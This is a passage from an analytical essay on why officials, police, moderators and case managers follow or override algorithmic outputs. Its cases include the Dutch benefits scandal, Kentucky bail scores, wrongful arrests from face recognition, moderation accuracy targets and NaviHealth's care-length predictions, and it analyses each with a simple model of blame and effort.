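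Applying the label could also save work. An internal memo from February 2016 proposed automatically applying it to anyone who owed more than €3,000, in order to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans quickly. Amnesty International treats this as the authority's actual practice, but the inquiry could not establish what happened to the proposal.

Some of the harm had nothing to do with blame or effort. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, describes a checkbox marked "1x1" that meant a person needed further assessment. Caseworkers at the national debt collection center had been told that it marked a verified case of fraud, which ruled out a personal repayment plan. Even a fair system of rewards would not have helped these caseworkers, because they saw no reason to doubt the mark. They also could not tell who had registered or changed a warning about a parent, so they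 had nobody to ask.

The authority's risk models could make such errors worse. The authority kept a list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, and a caseworker checked any new warning about someone on the list. Until 2019 it also used the list to train and test the models. A wrong suspicion could therefore lead to more checks of the same person and make the models more likely to flag similar people. According to Enbergs and colleagues, people stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

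### What happened to internal warnings

The authority also investigated parents in groups, without relying on the risk model to choose them. In 2013 it set up a team to find childcare agencies that organized fraud. When the team suspected an agency, the benefits department often stopped payments to every parent who used it. A manager described such groups as 80% bad and 20% good, but later said the figures were only an assumption. Senior officials decided to tell politicians that innocent parents would suffer. This task stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, and the inquiry found no record of what had happened to it.

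In one such case, the department decided in April 2014 to stop the allowances of about 300 parents, more than a month before the team inspected the agency's records. Investigators and prosecutors later concluded there was no evidence of fraud at the agency. By December 2019 the government had compensated 280 of the 287 parents in the group. The compensation was for how they had been treated, so it does not prove that all their paperwork was right, but it makes the estimate of 20% look far too low.

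Sandra Palmen, the department's technical coordinator, examined this case at its managers' request. In March 2017 she wrote that the department had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. She also asked how it could have stopped their benefits without a valid reason and then ignored their objections for two years. The managers discussed her memo the next day, but only to decide how to handle it. They kept asking the parents for documents. Later that year, two successive state secretaries (junior ministers) received briefings about the case that did not mention her advice. Parliament got the full text only in December 2020, after the inquiry had read the missing passages aloud at a hearing.

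Unlike a caseworker overriding an output, Palmen had a formal assignment, legal expertise and a recent court ruling on her side, and she was asking her managers to admit their own mistake. If they had accepted her advice, they would have had to explain why they had stopped the payments. They set her advice aside and avoided that explanation for more than two years.

Another warning got lost between two ministries. In December 2014, tax officials proposed that, except in cases of fraud, parents who had not paid their own contribution should repay only a proportionate amount. Eric Wiebes, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, agreed to call the social affairs minister if that minister's officials refused. They refused in January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes, and he never made the call.

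### Where the law left officials no choice

Even a brave official could not have overridden the all-or-nothing approach on her own. When the government was drafting the benefits law in 2004, its legal adviser, the Council of State, recommended a hardship clause that would have let the authority depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet rejected the clause, in effect because it thought such a large scheme had to be administered mechanically.

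In 2012 Frans Weekers, then the state secretary, wanted to recover only the missing contributions from parents who had used the agency De Appelbloesem. On December 19, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld full recovery in a similar case. Weekers's officials told him that he now had no other legal option, and he gave in. After that, a caseworker who waived a debt of €9,600 would have been defying the court as well as her managers.

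But the authority had helped create the rule that bound it. In 2009 the government's lawyer had advised that the authority could set a lower allowance instead of none, and that it should judge each case on its merits. He called the strict reading merely "arguable". The authority chose the strict reading, defended it in court, then treated the rulings as proof that it had no alternative. The court reversed its own position in October 2019, and the government introduced proportionate recovery that December.

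Political pressure had the same effect. In 2013 the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected Dutch benefits using fake addresses, and Weekers told the department's staff in person that they had to be tougher on fraud. He resigned the next year because a new requirement had delayed many people's payments, not because the authority had accused innocent parents.

A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts as well as the agencies. It found that business cases gave agencies an incentive to look for fraud "even where none existed", and warned that the same patterns were still in place.

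Better incentives alone would therefore not have spared the parents from having to repay the full amount. But they could have affected decisions the law left open, such as whether to tell a parent which document was missing, or whether to treat a late notice that childcare had ended as gross negligence.

### Polish counselors and the computed profile

Counselors in the Polish job centers described earlier had more formal freedom to change the category the algorithm had assigned, except where a local manager banned such changes.

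A ban alters the model. Until now, A has applied only when an override turns out to be wrong. If a manager objects to the change itself, the counselor pays A even when she is right, and she will override only if

qB > A + e.

If the blame is equal and overriding takes any effort at all, a counselor will never override, however sure she is. This may be the most damaging arrangement an office can adopt short of removing the override button. It leaves the written policy unchanged, so an auditor who read only the regulations would conclude that counselors were free to disagree.

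Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025) argues that earlier research on human oversight focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the conditions in which caseworkers supervise software. Her study of the Polish system identifies four types of factors that shape this supervision: policy, organization, professionalism and technology.

The blame model mostly concerns the second of these. A manager's ban and a workload that leaves no time to justify a change are both organizational problems. But the counselors' lack of training and clear guidance is closer to professionalism and policy. A counselor with neither may have no firm view about whether the category is wrong, so reducing the blame for changing it would not help her much. The Dutch reviewers saw a score without the reasons for it, which is a technology problem.

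### Bail judges in Kentucky

In the Dutch and Polish cases, the effect of blame is hard to separate from other factors. It is easier to isolate in Kentucky, which changed its bail law. Judges there usually decide within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail whether he must post money to be released. A court officer describes the case by telephone, and the judge decides in a few minutes.

By early 2011 the officers were using a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points for facts such as an earlier failure to appear in court. They told the judge only whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011 a new law kept the same scoring but recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. A judge could still require money bail by giving a reason, which could be a few spoken words such as "flight risk".

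Albright used this change to test two explanations of why recommendations influence people. If a recommendation matters only because it conveys information, the law should have had no effect, because judges could already hear the risk level. If a recommendation also protects judges from blame, they should have released more people without money bail, because they could point to the legislature's recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime.

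In about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend among high-risk defendants. Part of this increase could have come from new information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate scores, where the label changes but the recommendation does not, and estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she concludes that the recommendation itself raised releases without money bail by 30 to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

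She also looked at people charged with minor offenses who had no risk factors. A judge would hardly need a score to see that they were low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points.

The blame model predicts much the same. Here, overriding means demanding money from someone the law recommends releasing without it. A judge risks little blame for that, because if the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether he would have behaved. If A = 1, B = 9 and no effort is involved, she demands money whenever she thinks the chance of a new arrest or a missed court date is above 10%. If the recommendation reduces B to 4, the threshold rises to 20% and she releases more people.

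But Albright did not observe blame directly and says only that her results are consistent with this explanation. Having to give a reason also raised e slightly, which would push judges the same way. If B stayed at 9 and e rose from zero to 0.5, the threshold would rise from 10% to 15%. Still, a few spoken words seem too small an obstacle to explain so large a change. Some judges may have thought they should respect what the legislature wanted, and the data cannot separate this deference from self-protection.

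Albright cites anecdotes that support the blame explanation. In Milwaukee, the district attorney's office sought low bail for a man who later killed. The district attorney then faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. New York judges who released defendants under a bail reform routinely said in court that the law had forced them to.

After the rate of release without money bail rose 15 points from 31%, judges still overrode the recommendation and demanded money from more than half of the defendants it covered. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 points, but it rose by only 4. This increase was smaller than the rise in releases without money bail, probably because some defendants released without money bail would otherwise have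 paid and gone home anyway.

Black defendants also benefited less. Albright's earlier paper on the Kentucky law, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and require money bail when the defendant was Black than when he was white (reported in The Intercept, 2020). Judges may have thought that these Black defendants were more dangerous than their scores implied, or they may have expected more blame for releasing them. The law required judges to give a reason, but they could cite "flight risk" in either case, so the stated reason could not show which explanation was right.

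### Changing A, B and e

An employer can lower A by judging an override on what the worker knew at the time. If she gave a specific reason and checked what she reasonably could, a bad outcome would not count against her. In the first example, cutting A from 9 to 1 would lower her threshold from 95% to 75%. Also removing the effort would lower it to 50%. These numbers are illustrative, since A, B and e are hard to measure in a real office.

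Ending blame altogether could backfire. If A and B both fell to 0.2 and e stayed at 0.5, a worker who cared only about herself would never override, because the form would be more trouble than the worst she could face for following a wrong flag. An employer that wants a forgiving culture therefore has to make overriding easy too.

To lower e, the software can show why it flagged a case, so that the worker knows what to check. The employer can also require a reason for following a flag, as suggested earlier for immigration officials. If following takes effort f, the worker's threshold becomes

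(A + e − f) / (A + B),

and when the two efforts are equal they cancel out.

To raise B, an office has to trace wrong flags back to the officials who followed them. It could audit a sample of accepted flags and report every successful objection to the official who made the original decision. The second Dutch inquiry recommended cheaper access to legal aid, which would have a similar effect because more parents could challenge wrong decisions. But if B rises too far, officials may clear anyone who seems likely to complain. The employer first has to decide how much worse it is to cut off a family that qualifies than to pay one that doesn't, and then set A and B in the same proportion.

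A savings target discourages overrides. The Dutch government could have paid for the checks from an ordinary budget, without requiring the department to recoup any money. Or it could have kept a target but subtracted any money the department later had to refund. That would have worked only if the department decided objections quickly, since otherwise it could count the savings this year and leave the refunds to a later director.

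The Kentucky result suggests another remedy, which is to have rules that protect workers who give someone the benefit of the doubt. The Dutch authority stopped a parent's payments as soon as the model selected her file. If the rule had been to keep paying until an official found a specific error, an official who did so could have cited it if the parent turned out to be a fraudster. The state would have lost some money, because benefits are often hard to recover once spent.

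## Police officers facing risk scores and face matches

Police officers often disregard software recommendations about where to patrol, yet some have arrested people on little more than a face match, against their departments' rules. Spanish officers usually accept a score that estimates how much danger a domestic violence victim is in. Much of the difference comes from how much work it takes to follow each output and who finds out when it is wrong.

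### Patrol forecasts

Forecasting software uses records of past crimes to estimate where new ones are most likely. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe an early tool that gave police maps of high-risk squares 500 feet on each side. Officers were supposed to patrol the squares or park a car there. An officer can override such a forecast by patrolling somewhere else.

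A randomized trial in Philadelphia compared several ways of using forecasts from a program called HunchLab. In one, ordinary patrol officers learned which areas the program had picked. In two others, a marked or an unmarked car patrolled those areas and did not have to answer routine calls, according to a US Justice Department summary, CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia PA Predictive Policing Experiment 3PE*. Ratcliffe and his colleagues at Temple University found that property crime fell only with the marked cars, and probably by too little to affect the total for a whole police district. Crime in such small areas was so rare that the trial could have missed other effects. Still, there was no sign that telling busy officers about a forecast was enough to reduce crime, or that freeing them from routine calls was enough, since the officers in unmarked cars were also freed from those calls.

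Researchers also went on more than 100 ride-alongs with the officers in the dedicated cars. In *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher report that the forecasts clashed with officers' own sense of where and when crime happened, and did not adjust when conditions changed. In a conference paper, Fisher, Ratcliffe and Taylor add that some officers doubted software could match what they had learned on the job.

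The officers may have been right about the forecasts, but their experience was a poor test. Suppose a square has a 2% chance of a burglary during a shift, which could be many times the city's average. An officer who parks there will see nothing on 49 shifts out of 50, on average. If her presence scares off the burglar on the other shift, she will see nothing then either, so she can't tell from what she sees whether the forecast works.

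Officers also had reason to resent the software, because some of it could report how long they spent in each square. The sociologists Brayne and Christin found that police and legal professionals resisted predictive tools by dragging their feet or obscuring the data, partly because they feared losing their skills and being watched more closely by managers. Pruss notes that the police in this research were Los Angeles officers using a forecasting tool called PredPol. Brayne and Christin conclude that such tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organization. If an officer avoids a square without saying why, her department can't check whether she had information the software lacked.

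In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing, and Oakland followed in January 2021. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports both bans, but also reports that more departments than ever were using data-driven methods of some kind. Police have a reasonable case for forecasts if they send officers out to act on them. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a controlled field experiment, concluded that patrolling predicted hot spots seemed useful in small programs that paid attention to fairness between neighborhoods.

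### A score that officers may only raise

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police enter what they know into VioGén, a national system. Much of it comes from her answers to a questionnaire. The system estimates the risk that the man will attack her again and assigns a risk level, which determines her police protection and how closely officers follow the case. Officers reassess the risk periodically, as Spain's Interior Ministry explains in *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) reported around 60,000 active cases at any given time.

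*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) explains that an ambiguous question, or one asked at a bad moment, could produce too low a score and leave a woman without the protection she needed. Officers were therefore allowed to raise the score but not lower it. This makes sense if failing to protect a woman in danger is much worse than protecting one who turns out to be safe.

Officers seldom overrode the risk score. In most cases they trusted it despite warning signs, according to the same paper. The audit mentioned earlier found that they followed the system 95% of the time. Their changes to the other 5% of scores could in principle have corrected every score that was too low if 5% were too low, but at most half if 10% were.

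A rule that lets officers raise scores but not lower them leaves overly high scores uncorrected. If scores were too high in 2% of 60,000 cases, police would be giving 1,200 women more protection than they needed, possibly leaving less for others in greater danger. An officer who can't lower a score may still influence it by how she records a woman's answers, which would be harder to audit than an open override.

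It is also hard to tell which overrides were right. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that data on such cases usually omit what the police did. If an officer raises a woman's score and the extra protection prevents an attack, the record shows only that she suffered no further violence. Her case looks low-risk, and the override looks like a mistake. A model trained on these records might underestimate the danger to women like her.

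Spain overhauled the system in 2025, after criticism that it had failed to protect some women who were later harmed. The new version, VioGén 2, no longer rates anyone as "no risk" and requires more detailed information from police, according to StopVAW's *Spain* (2025), which summarizes a news report. It also automatically notifies users of developments in open cases, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025). Dropping the "no risk" level protects women whose officers would have accepted that rating without question. But more detailed questions help only if officers ask them carefully. The 95% figure predates the change, so it can't show whether officers now question the score more often.

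### Arrests that began with a face match

Face recognition software converts a photo of an unknown suspect, often a frame from a security camera, into a numerical template. It compares the template with those of stored photos, such as mugshots, and lists the closest faces with a similarity score for each. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a Florida lawsuit explains that a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two photos show the same person. If the culprit's photo isn't in the database, everyone on the list is the wrong person, though in a large database one of them may still look very much like the culprit.

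Departments therefore usually tell officers to treat a match as a lead and find other evidence before arresting anyone, but many officers haven't done so. For *Arrested by AI* (2025), Washington Post reporters examined records from 23 police departments that had kept enough detail to show what officers did after a match. Fifteen had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The departments were not a random sample, and the finding doesn't show what share of their arrests broke the rules.

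One of the people arrested was Christopher Gatlin. Matthew Shute, a detective near St. Louis, had struggled for months to identify the men who beat a security guard on a train platform. He ran a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask through the software, and Gatlin was among the results. The guard, who had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing, first picked out another man's photo. A second detective then urged him to picture the two men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. Police had no other evidence. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had removed an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Shute later said in court, when questioned by a lawyer, that he did not think this was a reliable way to identify someone.

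Shute's answer came long after the arrest, so it doesn't prove that he doubted the method at the time. But the city had already warned officers in its policy that results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision. In a 2024 letter to the state police, the ACLU of Maryland wrote that police in most of the known wrongful arrests had received such a warning.

The checks that officers skipped were often simple. The Post found that police had failed to collect key evidence in five of eight wrongful arrests and had ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Arrested by AI*. Yu and Wessler give examples in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, and New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight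 inches taller than the suspect. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

Even a correct match can lead to the wrong arrest. Miami police used face recognition to correctly identify Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's security video, but the bank had sent them the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate check for $1,500. Checking the time of the transaction would have cleared him, which a more accurate algorithm could not have done.

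In other cases, the warning got lost as the match passed between organizations. A bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition had identified Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, as a suspect. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her. She spent six months in jail. Officers can't question an AI output if they don't know they are looking at one, and the Dutch debt collectors who took a checkbox for proof of fraud had the same problem.

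Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, also spent about six months in jail. An investigator in West Fargo, North Dakota, had matched her social media photo to the picture on a fake ID, and a detective in neighboring Fargo requested the arrest warrant. Her bank records showed she was in Tennessee when the crimes occurred. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports these details from her lawsuit and adds that unrelated probation allegations were settled while she was in jail in Tennessee. Fargo's police chief at the time admitted errors in the investigation, according to Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026). Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported in December that the city had nevertheless asked the court to dismiss her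 claim.

### Why a photo lineup is weak corroboration

Many of the officers did look for confirmation, but they did it by asking a witness to pick the suspect from a set of photos. The software had chosen the suspect because he looked like the culprit. The other photos usually show people who resemble the suspect, and those people tend to look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who picks him may only be repeating the software's mistake. The ACLU's complaint says this happened in more than half of the 15 known cases.

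Evidence that has nothing to do with a suspect's face is a much better check on a face match than a witness identification, as some invented figures show. Suppose half of a department's matches are right, and a witness picks the suspect 80% of the time if he is the culprit and 60% of the time if he is an innocent lookalike. If the witness picks him, the chance that he is the culprit rises only from 50% to 57%. Now suppose the detective instead checks phone records, which would place the culprit near the scene 80% of the time but a lookalike only 1% of the time. The chance that the suspect is the culprit rises to almost 99% if his phone was there and falls to about 17% if it wasn't.

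Asking more people to compare the two photos has the same weakness. A trained examiner for the state of Michigan looked through hundreds of possible matches and picked Robert Williams. She testified that she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his lips. Detroit's police chief later blamed Williams's arrest on "sloppy" investigative work. A colleague comparing the same photos might well have agreed with the examiner.

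### What Detroit changed

Detroit's first face recognition policy, in 2019, already required a supervisor to approve each match and said that no match could be the sole basis for an arrest. Police arrested Woodruff in 2023 anyway, after a match and a photo lineup. In 2024 the city paid Robert Williams $300,000 and accepted much more specific rules, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

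- Officers may request a search only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, and only after training.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on a match before the detective receives it.
- A detective needs independent, reliable evidence against the suspect before showing his photo to a witness, and the witness must have seen the culprit in person.
- A match and a lineup identification together are not enough for an arrest. The detective needs further evidence, such as DNA or phone data.
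- Two commanders must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing.
- The warrant request must include a report on the match that lists any defects in the photo.

The penalty for a violation is dismissal, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. The agreement's rules on evidence are its most useful part. By contrast, the ACLU alleges that the policy in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, described matches as "strictly investigative leads" but did not specify how officers had to corroborate them. Police there arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, for trying to lure a child from a McDonald's where the suspect was said to be a regular. According to the complaint, the officer's warrant application omitted a license-plate search suggesting that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and the city has said it does not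 comment on pending litigation, according to Kiowa County Press' *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*.

Detroit police now rarely use the software. They ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, a 91% drop from 2023, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. Only one of the nine produced a lead, whereas 60% of the 115 requests in 2020 produced a possible match. The department attributes the decline to the new rules.

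With so few searches, another wrongful arrest is unlikely, but there is also little evidence on whether detectives would follow the rules if they used the software often. The agreement also required an audit of arrests back to 2017. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the department had finished the audit, but did not immediately provide a summary. The department said it has no figures on how often face recognition has led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can tell how many crimes it helped solve before the rules, or how many it would have solved since without them.

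Officers can also get around strict rules by asking someone else to run the search. Police in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly avoided local bans this way, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI* entry on the Post's reporting. Detroit police can ask the Michigan State Police to run searches, but the department says it reports these to its civilian oversight board.

Police agencies argue that giving up face recognition would also do harm. The Michigan State Police say a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive and putting the public at greater risk. Federal investigators used the software to help identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, and backed it up with phone locations and social media posts. The software is almost perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos, but the Post found no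 independent test of it under the conditions police usually work in. The fifteen known wrongful arrests are few for a tool that one company alone says 3,100 departments use, though the true number is probably higher because most states don't require police to disclose a search. Detroit's rules still allow a detective with a good photo and a phone record to use the tool.

### Why officers ignore one output and follow another

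Following a patrol forecast takes an officer's time and will probably produce no result she can see, so ignoring it saves effort. A face match gives a detective a name in a case that may have been stuck for months, and rejecting it means starting again. In the blame model from the previous section, e is below zero for the forecast and may be large for the match.

The blame an officer risks by overriding the system also depends on the tool. An officer who ignores a predicted burglary location is unlikely to be blamed for a break-in there, unless her department tracks her car. A detective who drops a correct face match may let a violent man go free, and the victim will want to know why. If the detective acts on a wrong match, the person arrested often has to prove the error, which took Gatlin more than two years. With VioGén, an officer who leaves a low risk score unchanged can point to the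 system if the woman is attacked, while raising the score may give the officer's colleagues more work.

Accuracy could also explain some of the pattern. A detective may have seen several matches turn out to be right, while patrol officers rarely see a forecast come true. No study here compared the same officers' use of two tools, so how much each explanation contributes is unknown. In the Philadelphia trial, officers in the dedicated cars patrolled the predicted areas as their main job, which suggests that managers can change what officers do with an output they doubt.

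Supervisors can catch a weak identification if they check the evidence as well as the paperwork. In the complaint against Gatlin, police wrote only that he "has been identified", without explaining how. A supervisor who read that sentence would have had no reason to object. On Detroit's form, the detective records what further investigation was done, with boxes for DNA, fingerprints, phone records and witness statements, and the two commanders have to approve or deny the request below it.

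Courts may now give officers elsewhere a stronger reason to check face matches. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested for check fraud after a face match. Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites Reuters. He also held that the detective could not claim qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established rights. The detective denies wrongdoing.

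The Post had already found four arrests in Florence that followed a match without independent corroboration. The local prosecutor defended the practice, saying officers had to be able to "use common sense and available methods". According to Osorio's complaint, a match alone could not establish a suspect's identity under Florence's existing policy. If the ruling stands, a detective who ignores a policy like that risks being held personally responsible. Indiana has gone further and, like Detroit, bars arrests based only on a match and a photo lineup.

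## Quality scores in content moderation and insurance review

A detective who decides not to pursue a facial recognition match can explain the decision to a supervisor, but content moderators and insurance reviewers handle so many cases that employers often judge them by a score instead. The score may measure, for example, how closely their decisions match a reference answer (the decision the employer treats as correct) or an algorithm's forecast. When the reference answer or forecast is wrong, a worker who decides the case correctly lowers her own score.

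### How a moderator gets an accuracy score

TikTok's software checks every video before it appears. It publishes the video if it finds nothing wrong, removes it if it is highly confident of a violation, and sends it to a moderator if it is in doubt. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to California's attorney general, adds that moderators also check reported videos, videos that are gaining a lot of views, and appeals. A tool marks suspicious items in the video frames to help moderators decide faster.

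Facebook divides the work similarly. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts 23.8 million removals of posts and other user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automated. Software made 99% of spam removals but only 11% of removals for violence and incitement, where a threat and a joke may use the same words.

Moderators have to decide quickly. A moderator who had 30 seconds per item would review 120 an hour, and spending five minutes looking up an unfamiliar slur would put her ten items behind. Meta reports a median of 0.9 hours to settle a complaint on Facebook and Instagram, but that figure measures how long the user waits and is little help in estimating how long anyone looks at the post.

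Meta says it regularly checks random samples of decisions by its software and its reviewers against its "expectations for policy enforcement". In 2019, moderators at a Facebook site in Tampa, Florida, run by the contractor Cognizant, had to reach 98% accuracy, and many apparently could not, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019). Vice reported that moderators at Cognizant's Arizona site said they could lose their jobs over low accuracy. Targets may have changed since then.

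A 98% target leaves little room for disputed decisions. In an audit of 100 items, a third mistake means failure. A moderator whose true accuracy is 98% would fail about one in three of these audits by chance.

Auditors can also be wrong. Moderators at a site in Arizona told The Verge that one auditor walked the floor promoting the idea that the Earth is flat (Newton, 2019). That doesn't prove he audited badly, but few people would want him to have the final say on misinformation. Moderators can contest an auditor's finding, but NYU Stern (2024) found that disputes with quality-control reviewers took time and attention and contributed to a "rancorous atmosphere". A moderator with a queue to clear may decide not to dispute a single lost point.

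### Harder queues as AI takes over

Platforms have moved much of their content moderation from people to software since 2025. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the company announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed more than 188 million videos, over 97% through automated detection. Lynda Ouazar, a TikTok moderator for three years, told Elton that people like her "protect the public" from what the software misses. Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that layoffs in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds more workers and that some of the work has moved elsewhere.

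Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the contractors. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. Although that headline refers to staff, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which relays the Financial Times report, describes a plan to give AI more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year.

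Meta has some evidence that automation will improve moderation decisions. In early tests, its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's announcement doesn't include who decided what counted as a mistake. Automation also spares moderators some disturbing material. TikTok says the number of videos its moderators removed as shocking or graphic fell by 60% during 2024.

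But the cases left for people are the difficult ones, so an accuracy target that was reasonable for the old queue may be unreasonable for the new one. Suppose a moderator gets 1% of easy items wrong and 6% of hard ones. When 80% of her queue is easy, she gets 2% wrong overall and just meets a 98% target. If software takes most of the easy items, leaving them as 20% of her queue, she gets 5% wrong and misses the target, even though she is as good at the job as before.

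### When the reference answer comes from a model

An employer that automates moderation will be tempted to automate the audit too, because paying a second person to review each sampled item is expensive. It might use a model's label as the reference answer, or show the auditor a form with the model's label already filled in.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 items and gets 50 wrong. One moderator is always right. Another copies the model's label every time. Their scores depend on who supplies the reference answers:

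| Reference answer | Moderator who is always right | Moderator who copies the model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer who is always right | 100% | 95% |
| The model's own label | 95% | 100% |
| Auditor who corrects 60% of the model's errors | 98% | 97% |
| Auditor who corrects 40% of the model's errors | 97% | 98% |

Suppose a model mislabels 50 of 1,000 items and a moderator corrects every error. If her quality score measures agreement with the model, she scores 95% and misses a 98% target. To meet the target, she can disagree with the model at most 20 times, so she has to leave at least 30 wrong labels in place.

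A human auditor who starts from a pre-filled answer may not help much. Let e be the share of items the model gets wrong and a the share of those errors that the auditor corrects, and assume the auditor never changes a correct label. A moderator who labels every item correctly scores 1 − e(1 − a), and one who always copies the model scores 1 − ea. The copier scores higher whenever the auditor catches less than half of the model's errors. If the model gets 5% of items wrong and the auditor catches 60% of those errors, the perfect moderator leads by only one percentage point, which an audit of 100 items could easily miss.

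The mistakes can then feed back into the software. Meta says its technology learns from its reviewers' labels, and that people check what a new tool would have done before the company fully launches it. If reviewers have learned to agree with the model to protect their scores, the next version trains on the current model's errors, which reviewers have marked as correct, and the people checking the new tool may approve the same errors.

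Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. This is a step toward model-made reference answers, though it measures the platform and not individual moderators. Prevalence figures depend on how the samples are labeled. The same page reports that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how people review samples. A model could make the labels more consistent, but it could also repeatedly mislabel the same slang or the same kind of painting. If a similar model made the original decisions, the measurement would not reveal those errors.

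### Staying within 1% of the forecast

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, managed nursing-home and rehabilitation care for people in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US government's health insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how long a patient would need that care. According to The Hospitalist's summary of the complaint in a lawsuit against the company, the algorithm compared the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with those of six million other patients in a database.

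The health news site STAT reported that NaviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees were under pressure to follow the projections or lose their jobs. The margin narrowed from 3% in 2022 to 1% in 2023, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Amber Lynch, a case manager the company had dismissed, told STAT, "I'm not an advocate, I'm just a moneymaker for this company."

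Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, describe a woman whose predicted stay was 16.6 days, and 1% of that is about four hours. The target is looser across a whole caseload, but still tight. A case manager with 100 such patients would have 1,660 predicted days and could go over by about 17. If one patient fell and needed two more weeks, she would use up most of that margin unless other patients left early. The total would be the same whatever a nurse's reason for wanting those two weeks. In terms of the blame model, the case manager is penalized for departing from the output even when she is right to do so.

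UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions. It told Healthcare Dive that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. A NaviHealth spokesperson also told KFF Health News that the company did not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. But according to records STAT obtained, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day prediction in arguing that the patient no longer met Medicare's criteria, two days before she was denied further payment. Her insurer was not UnitedHealth but another company that had hired NaviHealth. The algorithm may have had no formal role in coverage decisions while the target gave staff a strong reason to follow its predictions.

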